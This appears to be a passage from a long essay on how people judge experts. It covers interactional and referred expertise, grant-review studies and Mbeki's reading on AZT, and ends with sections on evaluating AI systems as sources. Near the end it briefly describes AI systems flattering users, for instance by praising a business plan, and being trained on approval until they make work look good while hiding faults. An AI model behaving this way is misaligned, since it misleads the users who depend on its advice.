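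Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, objected that Collins had not thought hard enough about what it is to have a body. They also objected to his putting activists, journalists, critics and science administrators in the same category as sociologists. Collins replied in *The trouble with Madeleine* (2004), and the dispute continued for years. Evan Selinger and other philosophers pointed out that Madeleine did have a body, with a front and a back, and could draw on that. Collins answers that if so little is enough, a person doesn't need much of a body to learn from conversation. In *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007), Dreyfus granted that Selinger and Collins each had a point but thought Collins still missed the importance of bodily engagement for full understanding.

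Ribeiro and Lima examined Madeleine's life in more detail. People fed, washed and carried her, and she could feel loved or sad, so her experience was hardly limited to language. Collins and Evans grant this for the sake of argument, and ask how she then came to understand the parts of other people's lives that she couldn't experience. Conversation seems the most likely explanation. But Collins and Evans concede elsewhere that Sacks's account is unreliable for this purpose because he was writing about something else.

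Every person who might judge a surgeon or a physicist has a body, so the dispute about Madeleine matters less for them than whether they need contact with the work itself. Ribeiro distinguishes three ways of learning, which are talking with practitioners, talking with them while also seeing the work, and doing the work. He and Lima hold that what people can understand depends on which of these they have done. They say there isn't a single example of anyone who became fluent through talk alone, and even Collins had visited all the detectors.

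Collins and Evans reply that these visits taught Collins little physics. A visitor to a large detector sees long concrete covers, steel tubes and a control room full of displays, most of which Collins doesn't understand. The visits were useful mainly because the physicists were there. Collins and Evans had also hoped that Francis Halzen, the director of the IceCube neutrino detector at the South Pole, would support their case, because he had never been to the Pole. But he had often visited the laboratory near his university where engineers built the components. He said he went there to talk to the engineers, but he may also have learned something from what he saw.

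A physicist working on a detector in Tokyo told Collins that stray light from inside its tube couldn't be causing its unexplained noise, because people could shake the tube without affecting the output. Collins passed this on to Gary Sanders, LIGO's project manager, who had believed the stray-light explanation. Collins can't remember whether he shook the tube himself, and Sanders certainly hadn't, but hearing about it changed Sanders's mind. Sanders was an experienced physicist, though, and could no doubt picture the experiment better than most people.

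The best evidence against Ribeiro and Lima comes from the experiment in which blind people posed as sighted, since they couldn't have learned to discuss televised tennis by watching it. Collins and Evans had expected the strong interactional hypothesis to fail here and were surprised that it didn't. The participants had lost their sight in early childhood, not at birth, so the judges had to ask only about adult life. The experiment makes it quite plausible that talk can replace seeing. But the participants had been talking with sighted people all their lives, so we can infer little from the experiment about how long a hospital manager would need to become fluent in radiation oncology.

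### How much fluency is enough?

Collins and Evans think that requiring researchers to pass a real Imitation Game would set an impossibly high standard for most of them. Collins passed after nearly ten years of deep immersion, whereas an ordinary fieldworker might have one or two. They suggest asking instead how long a person has spent talking with the specialists, and whether she could pass an ideal game limited to technical substance. If she couldn't, as is usually the case, they suggest she ask which kinds of question she would fail and whether they matter for what she wants to say.

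An outsider can at least check the time spent. The imaginary game is much less useful, because the player marks her own answers. Collins warned the readers of his argument with Barish that a clear explanation can make people feel they understand physics when they don't. The same feeling could easily mislead someone imagining how well she would answer a physicist's questions.

Plaisance and Kennedy (2014) want a broader definition of interactional expertise that includes anyone who can talk interestingly and productively with specialists, because they hope to bring more people with relevant knowledge into research. They can cite Collins and Evans, who in 2002 defined it as enough expertise to "interact interestingly with participants" and analyse them sociologically. Collins and Evans reply that they wrote this to persuade sociologists to take expertise seriously, and never meant it as a qualification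 for contributing to technical debates. They call the broader idea "interactional expertise lite" and worry that it would admit parents who campaigned against the MMR vaccine without ever having spent time among vaccine researchers.

The right standard probably depends on the job. Someone who can talk productively with oncologists may be very useful for explaining to them what patients fear. Deciding which of two oncologists is right needs a stricter standard, and even Collins's fluency might not meet it.

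### Fluency and judgement

Someone can pass an Imitation Game by saying what a competent member of the group would say, yet be unable to choose between experts, which requires telling which of two competent-sounding answers is better. A pretender could learn the accepted answer to every question physicists have settled and still have no basis for judging the questions on which they disagree. A physicist might be in the same position, so if the game's judge can't tell the two apart, that doesn't show that either of them can choose well between experts.

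Specialists also judge one another by things that rarely come up in a technical question. In 1996, Weber published a paper claiming that the gravitational waves he thought he had found years earlier coincided with gamma-ray bursts, flashes of high-energy radiation from space. Collins asked around and found that only he had read it. Physicists ignored the paper because they had stopped believing Weber's claims, though to an outsider it looked like possible Nobel Prize work. In 2015, Collins and his colleagues tested the paper on the software that screens submissions to the main online archive of physics papers, and it found nothing wrong. In *Transmuted Expertise* (2011), Collins and Martin Weinel called this kind of knowledge about fellow experts domain-specific discrimination.

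Collins and Evans treat some ability to judge experts as part of interactional expertise, and say that a person who has it knows which papers the specialists take seriously. On that definition, a good score on the eight technical questions in the 2015 game can't be enough to show that someone has interactional expertise, because none of them was about whose work to trust.

Collins's own experience suggests that a person can lose the ability to judge the people in a field while keeping most of their command of its language. By 2015 he was going to about one physics meeting a year. He still scored 25 to the specialists' 27, but he felt he could no longer judge the credibility of a good proportion of the people in the field. In the first two days after LIGO picked up a signal that September, he saved 104 emails from 45 people, of whom he roughly knew only 20. He thinks he would have known about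 40 a few years earlier. He reckoned that a few emails or telephone calls would fill the gaps in his physics, but that relearning people's competence and biases would take years. This is one man's estimate of his own decline, though he had little reason to exaggerate it.

Collins's marks in the 2015 game are the best evidence that fluency brings some ability to judge. He gave the gravitational-wave physicists 23 on average and the astronomers 13, a slightly larger gap than the specialists found between them. The two social scientists who didn't know his work could hardly tell the groups apart. But the social scientists who did know it also put the groups in the right order, with a smaller gap. People like them had scored only 17 when they answered the questions, so a little familiarity may be enough to tell specialists from outsiders.

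An optical physicist from another university also marked the answers, giving the specialists 25 and Collins only 19. The gravitational-wave physicists had barely seen a difference. Collins was puzzled and suspected that style played a part. A particle physicist who marked the same answers found almost no difference between any of the groups, so the gap in the optical physicist's scores may not need explaining.

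None of this shows that Collins could have told a better gravitational-wave physicist from a worse one, and his answer to one of the questions suggests that he sometimes couldn't. The question was about what sorts of noise a future detector would avoid by being underground. Collins thought the main one came from the changing gravitational pull of air moved by the wind. He would have been right a decade earlier, but since then physicists had come to worry more about tiny ripples in the ground. When he marked the specialists' answers, he thought they were all wrong and he was right, and he discovered his mistake only after many inquiries. A patient or a minister relying on him would have had no warning, because he was confident and still spoke the language well.

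The argument with Barish is another reason for caution. Collins had found a real gap in the case for going ahead, but after an upgrade LIGO's detectors picked up gravitational waves, so no unknown source of noise had proved fatal. The episode shows that a fluent outsider can argue well for the more pessimistic of two experts without being able to settle which to believe, though it doesn't prove that Barish was entitled to his confidence in 2000. Collins himself wrote that he wasn't really contradicting Barish, "because nothing turns on what I think". In his view, decisions in such a specialised science belong to the scientists who have to answer for them.

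Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024), in *Virtual diversity*, nevertheless maintain that interactional expertise gives people enough understanding to make sound technical judgements. They cite sports coaches and technical managers, who can't carry out the procedures they oversee. Collins and Evans have elsewhere added reviewers of papers and grant applications. These examples show that institutions rely on such people, but not how often their judgements are right. A direct test, which neither gravitational-wave game provided, would give fluent outsiders, practitioners and novices the rival arguments from old disputes as they stood at the time, and compare their choices with the answers specialists have since settled on.

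Managers are also a difficult example, because many of them have worked as scientists in another field. Collins and Evans say it is unclear whether these managers' ability comes from the language they have learned or from their earlier experience, and that it doesn't seem to matter much. But it matters to anyone choosing between a sociologist who has spent ten years talking to physicists and an engineer with ten years' experience building something else.

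## Referred expertise: judging one field with experience of another

The engineer would be using referred expertise. "Referred" is used here as in "referred pain", which a patient feels in the leg when the problem is in the back. Many managers of large science projects have referred expertise.

Gary Sanders, LIGO's project manager, came to gravitational waves from another part of physics. One of LIGO's leaders recalled in an interview with CERN Courier that Sanders had been a student of the particle physicist Samuel Ting and had then run projects at Los Alamos. LIGO had plenty of people who understood the physics and the instruments, but it needed more people who could develop the most advanced technology, as well as better engineering and project management. Sanders thought that running a large facility "requires experience and skills not usually found in the repertoire of research scientists".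 If so, being a good physicist would not have been enough to prepare him for the job.

A manager who has built one large machine has probably watched part of it stay "nearly finished" for a year, so in a new field he asks what is left to do and ignores the percentage. He has probably seen some technical disputes end because somebody took a measurement and others because the money ran out, so he has some idea which disputes are worth waiting for. He has likely also heard specialists bluff, and may have bluffed himself.

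Someone who moves to a new field still has to learn its current state. Sanders, for example, had to learn from Collins why stray light couldn't explain the noise in the Tokyo detector.

LIGO went on to detect gravitational waves, which is some evidence that managers like Sanders can do well. But LIGO is one project, and its managers were not the only people who changed. Many scientists also left, as Sanders discussed in the Caltech Archives' *Gary H. Sanders Oral History Interview* (1998). To find out how much experience in a nearby field helps, we need to study many managers or judges.

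### Doctors who run hospitals

A doctor who becomes a hospital's chief executive oversees many specialties she has never practised. In *Physician-leaders and hospital performance*, Goodall (2011) asked whether hospitals run by doctors do better than those run by professional managers. She took the top 100 American hospitals for cancer, for digestive disorders and for heart disease from a 2009 *US News and World Report* ranking, and identified who ran each one. Doctors ran 51 of the cancer hospitals, 34 of the digestive hospitals and 37 of the heart hospitals, although they ran fewer than 4% of American hospitals overall. In all three lists, the hospitals run by doctors scored an average of 8 or 9 points higher out of 100, which is about two-thirds of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread).

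Goodall says that this doesn't prove doctors run hospitals better. The best hospitals may prefer to hire doctors. The ranking also gives weight to a hospital's reputation among specialist doctors, who may think well of a hospital run by a fellow doctor. A few outstanding hospitals may account for much of the gap in the averages, since the scores of the doctor-led cancer hospitals were about four times as spread out as those of the others. Goodall partly addressed this last problem by using ranks instead of scores and, separately, by leaving out hospitals that appeared in more than one list. The association remained both times.

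A bigger problem for our purposes is that Goodall recorded only whether each executive had a medical degree. A cancer surgeon who runs a cancer hospital knows much of its work first-hand, whereas a psychiatrist in the same job would have to rely much more on experience from another specialty. We can't tell from her figures whether the surgeon would do any better.

### Judges near and far

Distance is easier to measure among scientists who review grant proposals, because their publications show what they have worked on. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment built into a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition asked for ideas about diseases of the endocrine system, which produces the body's hormones, and attracted 150 proposals. The researchers recruited 142 accomplished scientists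 from the school, roughly a third of whom had published on these diseases, and gave each one 15 randomly chosen proposals with the names removed. A librarian tagged every proposal with standard medical keywords. A judge counted as more distant from a proposal when its keywords overlapped less with those on the judge's own papers.

On a ten-point scale, the closest judges scored a proposal about one point lower than the most distant ones. This gap is large, given that the standard deviation of the scores was only 1.7 points after the researchers adjusted for differences in proposal quality and judge strictness.

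The distant judges' scores were higher than the close judges' but no more scattered. Boudreau and colleagues think the close judges noticed more about each proposal, and that most of what they noticed was bad. This seems plausible. Any competent medical researcher can see why a cure for a disease would be valuable, but it may take someone who has tried something similar to see why the proposed one won't work. Krisch reports in *Tough Crowd* that Stephen Gallo and his co-workers also found that the harshest reviewers are often those who know the field best. If Boudreau and colleagues are right, judges who rely on referred expertise tend to be too generous, and we should discount their approval somewhat.

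But the experiment doesn't show that the close judges were right. Nobody knows which of the 150 ideas were best, and a judge can score harshly without being good at telling strong ideas from weak ones. Boudreau and colleagues calculate that ranking the proposals by the closest judges' scores alone would have moved the average proposal by about 32 places. That is a lot of movement, since two random orderings of 150 proposals would differ by about 50 places, but some of it must be chance because the new ranking rests on fewer opinions. Some indirect evidence suggests that the close judges were better at distinguishing among the strongest proposals. All the judges were also medical researchers, so even the most distant were much nearer to the subject than a physicist or a lawyer would have been.

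Both close and distant judges gave low marks to the most novel proposals, those that combined topics in ways rarely or never seen in the medical literature. These proposals may have been worse. If they weren't, knowing the field well didn't help judges recognise good ideas that departed from it.

### Knowledge and loyalty

Reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, seem to be kinder to applicants whose work they have cited. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, matched almost 100,000 grant applications to the committees that judged them. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Better scientists attract more citations, so a simple comparison would have confused closeness with quality. Because permanent committee members have more influence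 than temporary ones, Li compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of members but by different numbers of permanent members. Each extra permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by about 3%, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation of extra quality would have.

To measure quality, Li counted citations to papers that the applicants published on the same topic soon after the review. She could also do this for rejected applications, because scientists who apply for these grants have often nearly finished the work. Close reviewers favoured their own area, but they were also better at identifying applications that would do well. Li estimated that treating close applicants like any others would remove both the favouritism and the knowledge, and lower the quality of the research funded by 2 to 3%. The American Economic Association's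 *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives a figure of around 3% for the published study. In the study itself, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li says only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

A judge from another field is less likely to play favourites, but on these figures the harm from knowing less slightly outweighs the benefit of being fairer. The margin is small and depends on using citations to measure quality. Reviewers who know a field well may partly be predicting what their colleagues will like, and those colleagues do much of the citing.

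Close reviewers were kinder at the NIH and harsher at the medical school. Boudreau and colleagues point out that NIH reviewers know whose application they are reading and discuss it in committee, whereas their own judges worked alone and did not know the applicants' names. The two studies also measured closeness differently, so anonymity may not fully explain the difference. If it explains much of it, a funder could keep specialist reviewers and hide applicants' names, although specialists in a small field may guess them.

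### Eminence doesn't carry over

An eminent scientist from another field may be a poor substitute for a specialist. Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, examined 16,636 reviews of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder of research. They used a language model to measure how close each proposal was to the reviewer's own publications, then followed the funded projects for at least five years. Only scores from reviewers who had worked on similar topics predicted how many papers and citations a project would produce. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence over what the foundation funded, but their predictions were no better than anyone else's.

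The close reviewers were usually right about the proposals they marked down, but many of those they marked highest did much less well than they expected. These errors made their forecasts less accurate on average than the other reviewers', even though only the close reviewers' scores distinguished good projects from bad. Franzoni and colleagues don't know whether the close reviewers overrated the importance of their own subject or deliberately promoted it.

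This study is weaker evidence than the experiment at the medical school, because the foundation didn't assign reviewers at random and nobody can observe how a rejected project would have turned out. Franzoni and colleagues correct statistically for the missing outcomes. Still, the study bears directly on referred expertise and suggests that committees listen to distinguished outsiders more than they should.

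### Experience of a method

Some people can judge work in another field because they know the method it uses. A statistician may know nothing about the heart and still see that a trial of a heart drug had too few patients. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviews 52 experiments on peer review, including several in which journals added such a reviewer. In one trial at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica*, papers improved by about 4.5 points on a scale of reporting quality after ordinary review, and by about 9 points when a reviewer trained in statistics or epidemiology also read them. Giving the reviewers a checklist instead made almost no difference.

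In a trial at three BMJ journals, librarians who specialised in searching the medical literature helped judge papers that summarise earlier research. Editors were about 14 percentage points more likely to reject a paper at the first decision if the trial had assigned it a librarian. The remaining papers did not describe their searches measurably better, but Boudreau points out that the weakest searches may have been in the papers the editors had already rejected.

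These trials added a reviewer without removing one, so having an extra reviewer may explain part of the effect. Boudreau concludes that changing who makes the central judgement matters more than adding people with auxiliary skills. But the statisticians, at least, seem to have helped, and their task was narrower than that of the eminent scientists at Novo Nordisk. They judged the part of a paper that their experience covered and could leave the rest to the doctors.

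Franzoni and colleagues explain a limit of referred expertise. Suppose applicants claim that a certain method is the best way to solve a problem. A reviewer who knows the method from another field can tell whether it is likely to work, but not whether it is better than what others are already trying, unless the proposal mentions those alternatives. Applicants who claim their method is the best have little reason to mention them.

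### Generalists and the speed of AI

Superforecasters have outstanding records of predicting geopolitical events, and their skill might carry over to almost any subject. Recent AI progress has been a hard test of this. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts about AI with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts also expected too little but came closer, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning at a combined rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July.

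Todd's forecasts were higher than most but still too low. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September. He explains that progress sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Such caution is sensible in many fields. A specialist, though, might have had better reasons to expect the new trend to continue, reasons that a good general forecaster couldn't have worked out from past trends alone.

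This is weaker evidence for specialists than it looks. Most of the misses were about how fast AI would improve, so any group that expected rapid progress would have done better on nearly every question, whether or not it knew more. If progress had stalled, the company heads would have seemed to be just promoting their companies. Because they gain from high expectations, a novice following Goldman's advice about interests would have discounted their forecasts and been worse off.

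The specialists also got one forecast badly wrong. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic growth. Knowing how slowly economies usually change may have been more useful for that forecast than knowing about AI.

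Expertise in AI doesn't seem to carry over to politics very well either. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews the well-known forecast *What 2026 Looks Like* and finds that most of its technical predictions held up, while most of those about politics and culture did not. This is only one forecast, but it is a reason to be wary of treating someone who was right about AI models as an authority on what governments will do with them.

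### What experience could carry over to AI?

Organisations that test AI systems may want to hire from several older fields that deal with similar problems. Aviation accident investigators are an obvious choice because they know how to work back from a wreck to its causes, and how several small unreported failures can add up to a crash. But an investigator can often take a broken part to a laboratory and see where it cracked, while an AI system's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, and there may be no broken part to find. Investigators' knowledge of organisations will probably carry over better than their knowledge of machines.

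An auditor is used to choosing which of a company's records to check, rather than letting the company choose. She would be quick to ask whether an AI developer had published all its test results or only the good ones. She would be less able to say whether the tests were the right ones, because accountants have long-established rules about what to measure, and people who test AI have far fewer.

Intelligence analysts have experience with sources who may be lying. They ask how an informant could have known what he reports and what he stands to gain from reporting it. The first question seems just as useful when the source is an AI system. The second is riskier, because a system can produce a falsehood without a motive, and an analyst trained to look for motives may mistakenly infer one.

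Researchers who study animal minds may have the most to offer. They are used to subjects that appear to understand a task but are responding to something else, such as a slight movement by the tester, and they know how to design a test that removes the clue. Like the statisticians' experience, theirs is of a method, and much of it doesn't depend on the subject being an animal. One complication is that a language model, unlike a chimpanzee, may have been trained on published papers describing its test.

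All this is armchair reasoning, and a long career in aviation or auditing is not evidence that it is right. Researchers have tested journal reviewers by planting errors in a manuscript, a method that Boudreau considers the cleanest benchmark in his review. Someone could plant flaws in reports on AI systems and give the same reports to auditors, AI specialists and equally able people with neither background. The last group is essential because if they found as many flaws as the auditors did, auditing experience would have contributed nothing. The scoring would also have to count false alarms, or a judge who objected to everything would get the top score. If the auditors noticed missing test results that the AI specialists overlooked, but did no better than the last group on the other flaws, it would make sense to hire them to look for missing results but not to judge whether the system was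 safe.

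## What people without specialist knowledge can judge

Most people who have to judge an expert can't speak the language of the field and have never worked in a neighbouring one. But they have dealt with salesmen, employers and relatives, and they can often tell when somebody has a motive to lie. Collins and Evans call this ability ubiquitous discrimination because nearly everyone has it. In *Expertise and public policy*, a guide from Australia's Parliamentary Library, Thomas and Buckmaster (2013) recommend it to politicians who can't follow a technical argument but have to decide who to believe.

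### Judging people and judging work

In *Transmuted Expertise*, Collins and Weinel use the Moon landings to show how well people can judge a technical claim without specialist knowledge. Scientists usually defend the landings with technical details, such as the radio silence while the spacecraft was behind the Moon, or how slowly the dust settled. Collins and Weinel point out that NASA could have faked all of these. Ordinary people have a better argument. Somebody would have leaked a hoax on that scale, and the Soviet Union had a strong motive to expose one but never did. Technical knowledge is less useful from a distance. Even American astronauts, watching the first Soviet spacewalk on television in 1965, seriously considered that it might be fake.

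Few cases are as clear as this, and people often have little besides manner and appearance to judge by. Collins and Weinel suggest that television viewers distrusted the chairman who crashed a train into a nuclear fuel flask partly because of his baggy suit and told-you-so manner. There were good reasons to doubt his demonstration, but the suit was not one of them, because he also wore it when he was telling the whole truth.

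Local discrimination means judging a source through acquaintance with particular people or institutions. Neighbours of the Windscale-Sellafield plant had spent years comparing what its spokesmen said with what happened, so they had good reason to discount the next announcement. But this experience was little help in judging other nuclear plants, and it would have misled them if an honest manager had taken over. Even long acquaintance may not show whether someone has the relevant knowledge. A patient who has seen the same family doctor for 14 years knows whether she listens and takes trouble, but probably not whether she is up to date on a rare cancer.

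Technical connoisseurship means judging the work instead of the worker. Collins and Evans describe it as experience "within the conventions of judgment rather than experience of the skill itself". An architect who has inspected hundreds of tiled floors can tell a good one from a bad one and recommend a tiler. But he is likely to miss faults that don't show in the finished work, such as damp plaster under the tiles, which may cause them to come loose a year later.

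Downward discrimination requires knowing more than the person being judged. A chess club player can see that a beginner has blundered because he can see the better move. If a grandmaster gives away a rook, the club player can't tell whether it is a blunder or a trap, because the reason for the move may lie further ahead than he can calculate. Judgement that depends on understanding the work is therefore reliable only when the judge is the more expert of the two, though this limit doesn't apply to judging motives or character.

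The person who knows less often doesn't realize it, because noticing a mistake and failing to understand something can feel exactly the same. Collins had this experience in the 2015 gravitational-wave game, when he thought the specialists were all wrong about underground detectors and later found that his own knowledge was out of date. In chess, the result soon shows who was right, but in other fields that may take years. Anyone who thinks that every specialist in a field has made the same simple error should at least consider that he may be the one who has misunderstood.

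### What Mbeki read about AZT

Thabo Mbeki judged experts who knew more than he did, on a question where mistakes lead to deaths. In 1994, a clinical trial showed that AZT cut the risk that a pregnant woman with HIV would infect her baby by about two-thirds. South Africa planned pilot programmes, then shelved them in late 1998 to save money. On 28 October 1999, Mbeki told the second chamber of parliament that scientists had described the drug as dangerous in a large body of literature, and he urged members to read it on the internet.

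Weinel (2008), in *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts*, traced what Mbeki had read. Mbeki's interest began with a manuscript by Anthony Brink, a lawyer, who had collected quotations from scientific papers about AZT's toxicity. Brink told Weinel that he had dealt only with the drug's risks. According to the Helen Suzman Foundation's *Aids and AZT*, people believed that Brink had also referred Mbeki to a website promoting the theory that HIV doesn't cause AIDS. Mbeki consulted some scientists at a South African medical university a few months before the speech. One South African scientist told Weinel that the contact was brief, and that Mbeki stayed in touch only with those who thought AZT too toxic to use.

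Weinel searched hard for peer-reviewed papers that clearly said the risks of AZT outweighed its benefits. He found one, published in November 1999, after the speech. Collins and Weinel list several warning signs in it that an outsider could have noticed without knowing any pharmacology. It appeared in a little-cited journal with a history of publishing fringe research, it relied mainly on studies from the 1980s and early 1990s, and its main authors were known for claiming that nobody had proved that HIV exists. Collins and Weinel call the ability to notice such signs sociological discrimination, and they think that people who study how science works have more of it than most.

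Mbeki's first mistake seems to have been relying on papers selected by an advocate, Brink, which is a simpler mistake than not knowing which papers the specialists ignored. None of the papers that Brink quoted against AZT concluded that its risks outweighed its benefits, and Mbeki might have learned this by reading them to the end.

The government resisted until July 2002, when South Africa's Constitutional Court ordered it to make nevirapine, another drug that reduces the risk to babies, available in public hospitals. Weinel roughly estimates that a national programme would have prevented 105,000 infections over three years. About 70,000 babies caught HIV from their mothers each year, and he assumed that AZT would have protected half of them. He also assumed that the programme would have reached every mother from the first day, so the true figure may well be lower.

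### Telling a real controversy from a fake one

Weinel's advice for politicians is less ambitious than Goldman's advice for novices. He tries to say only whether a controversy is genuine enough to affect policy, not which expert is right. He imagines waking up convinced that kiwi fruit causes lung cancer and sending out a press release. Newspapers run the story, kiwi eaters with lung cancer come forward, and scientists deny the link. There is now a public controversy, but no government should ban kiwis because of it.

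Weinel proposes four tests for whether a scientific controversy is genuine for policy purposes. The claim must be meant to fit with existing science, even if it would overturn part of it. The person who started the controversy must have relevant expertise, with or without certificates. Somebody must have done research that supports the claim, and specialists must still be arguing about it. A controversy that fails any test is counterfeit for policy purposes, although the claim might still be true.

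The MMR scare fails the third test. Andrew Wakefield, the doctor who started it, specialized in gut diseases and probably knew enough to have an opinion. But his 1998 paper described only 12 children and said it had not proved an association between the vaccine and the children's condition. Any journalist who read that far could have seen that Wakefield went further at his press conference than the paper did.

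The fourth test is much harder for an outsider to apply. In the early 1990s, Weber lobbied members of Congress against funding LIGO, claiming that his own detectors were just as sensitive as the ones it planned to build. He could cite two published papers, and in 1992 another physicist published a refutation. Physicists had already rejected Weber's claims at conferences in the 1980s but hadn't bothered to do so in print. They published the refutation only because politicians might listen to him. A congressman going by the journals would have seen an unresolved dispute, and could have learned otherwise only from someone who knew the field.

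The second test also gives an odd result for AZT. Weinel rules that controversy out because Mbeki lacked expertise, but Mbeki was repeating claims made by others, some of them scientists. It would make more sense to rule it out because specialists had stopped taking the claims seriously.

### Can novices choose well?

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is the leading optimist about laypeople's ability to judge scientific testimony. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she sets out criteria for judging whether scientists are trustworthy and whether they agree, and argues that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can easily apply them to global warming. She also notes that surveys find a gap between public opinion and the scientific consensus. If the criteria are as easy to apply as she says, many people must not be using them.

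Johnny Brennan doubts that novices can easily use the criteria for judging experts. He argues that novices who already hold a wrong opinion need the criteria most but are the least likely to use them properly, because they lack the necessary background and resist correction. He proposes that novices examine their own reliability as they would an expert's. Two critics thought he was still too optimistic, and he agreed with them in a reply in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective. *Second-order assessment of scientific expert claims and sharing epistemic burdens* describes a suspended Ebola vaccine trial in Ghana as a case in which laypeople struggled to judge experts, and proposes that scientists share the work of assessment by making themselves easier to assess.

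The philosopher Alexander Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, is more pessimistic because he concentrates on experts who may gain from being believed, a situation he thinks is very common. A good coach can teach an expert to reply confidently to every objection, even those she can't answer. Declarations of interest add little when the interest is already well known, as with surgeons, who earn money from surgery. Guerrero has more faith in an expert's record of honesty, such as whether she has faked data, quoted opponents out of context or kept repeating a claim without responding to public refutations. Laypeople can rarely find this information, though they can understand much of it.

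He therefore wants a neutral body to run a public database of experts that records their successes and lapses. A journalist could pick a hundred qualified people from it at random and see how opinion divides, instead of calling whoever is easiest to reach or most quotable. The public would then have much less work to do in judging individual experts, though someone would still have to judge the people who run the database.

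Thomas and Buckmaster suggest using several cues together, since each has its own weaknesses. This is sensible if the cues tend to fail separately. But a rich industry can hire many articulate, well-qualified experts, and Guerrero notes that some industries have even set up their own journals. A novice who checks four cues may then be misled by all of them, because the same industry paid to influence each one.

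How well novices can judge experts also depends on the field. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field obvious if ordinary people can see whether its experts succeed. You can test an axe-thrower by handing him an axe, and you can trust aeronautical engineers as a group because planes rarely crash. Other fields are subtle but have links to obvious ones. Few people can judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it and their reactors work. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it has no test that ordinary people can apply and no link to a field that has one, so that only experts can recognise other experts. He thinks morality and art are likely examples.

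Someone with poor judgement on a cognitive island will tend to choose advisers who have the same faults. Their agreement makes him more confident, and he goes on to choose worse advisers. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest.

Yet Nguyen thinks expert advice can still be useful on an island. Most people know something about morality, for instance, and a person with partial knowledge can recognise someone with more. He gives the example of an academic adviser who keeps producing new arguments that, on reflection, change his student's mind. After this has happened often enough, the student has reason to think the adviser is the better judge. Collins and Evans's rule seems to leave out this way of judging someone more expert. It takes time, though, and a gifted persuader might make the same impression.

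Without social cues or results to go on, novices may do little better than chance at identifying specialists. In Collins's 2015 game, the two markers who didn't know his work saw only anonymous answers and could hardly tell the specialists from the outsiders, though two people are too few to show much about the public.

People may judge sources better when they can see results. In *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, Douven and Kriegeskorte used a large set of real people's probability judgements to simulate communities whose members gradually gave more weight to those who outperformed them. The communities learned whom to trust even though nobody was labelled an expert at the start, and they learned faster when members shared reputations. This is encouraging for fields where results are easy to see, but it offers less to the man with prostate cancer because he makes his choice only once.

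### When the source is an AI system

Many of these cues depend on facts about people. A person who talks easily about kidney disease has usually spent years learning about it, so fluency is weak evidence of knowledge. An AI system can write just as fluently about a disease that doesn't exist. It can also answer every objection immediately, without appearing flustered, so it resembles Guerrero's coached expert even if nobody meant to coach it.

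Admitting ignorance is a more promising cue. Skipper argues in *The Humility Heuristic* that people worth trusting admit what they don't know. But a developer can train a system to say "I'm not certain", and the phrase is informative only if the system uses it more often when it is wrong. A user can check this by asking fifty questions whose answers she already knows, but she is then relying on the system's track record rather than its manner.

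People also trust an expert more when she shares the risk. Guerrero gives the example of the officials in charge of preparing a Chinese airline's computers for the year 2000, who were on a plane when the year began. An AI system has no life or career to lose. Its developer has a reputation to protect, but one bad answer among millions may not affect the company, even if it seriously harms the person who acted on it.

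The system's motives are hard to read, if it has any in the ordinary sense, but the company probably wants people to keep using the product. That is a reason to be careful when the system praises your business plan. Ubiquitous discrimination works here much as it does with a salesman, though it doesn't show whether a particular answer is false.

The argument about the Moon landings also applies fairly well to public claims about AI. If a company announces that its system can do something, and rival companies could easily test this and would gain by exposing a falsehood, their silence is some evidence that the claim is true. Their silence is no evidence that advice the system gave one person in private is correct.

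Checking for consistency is easier with an AI system than with a person. A user can ask a chatbot the same question twenty times in slightly different words, which few doctors would tolerate. If the answers conflict, at least some of them are wrong. If they agree, that is much weaker evidence that they are right than agreement among twenty doctors would be, because the same fault in the system could produce the same error every time.

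Someone who uses a system every day also acquires a kind of local discrimination. An accountant may learn that the system handles tax law well and makes mistakes with dates. This knowledge is valuable, but it can become outdated when the developer replaces the model, and it is little help in judging the system's medical advice.

Connoisseurship is the kind of judgment least weakened when an AI system does the work, because it doesn't depend on knowing who did it. An architect can judge an AI system's floor plan the same way he would judge a junior colleague's. But if the developers trained the system on people's approval, it may have become better at making plans look good than at avoiding faults that are hard to see.

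Downward discrimination works only while the user knows more than the system does. A tax lawyer who finds a clause that looks absurd in an AI system's draft may have caught a mistake, or she may have missed the reason for it. She can ask the system to explain, and a good explanation may point her to something she can check in the statute. But if the explanation is also too hard for her to check, she can't tell whether the clause is a mistake, and she may not realize this.

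## Courts as judges of experts: the Daubert standard

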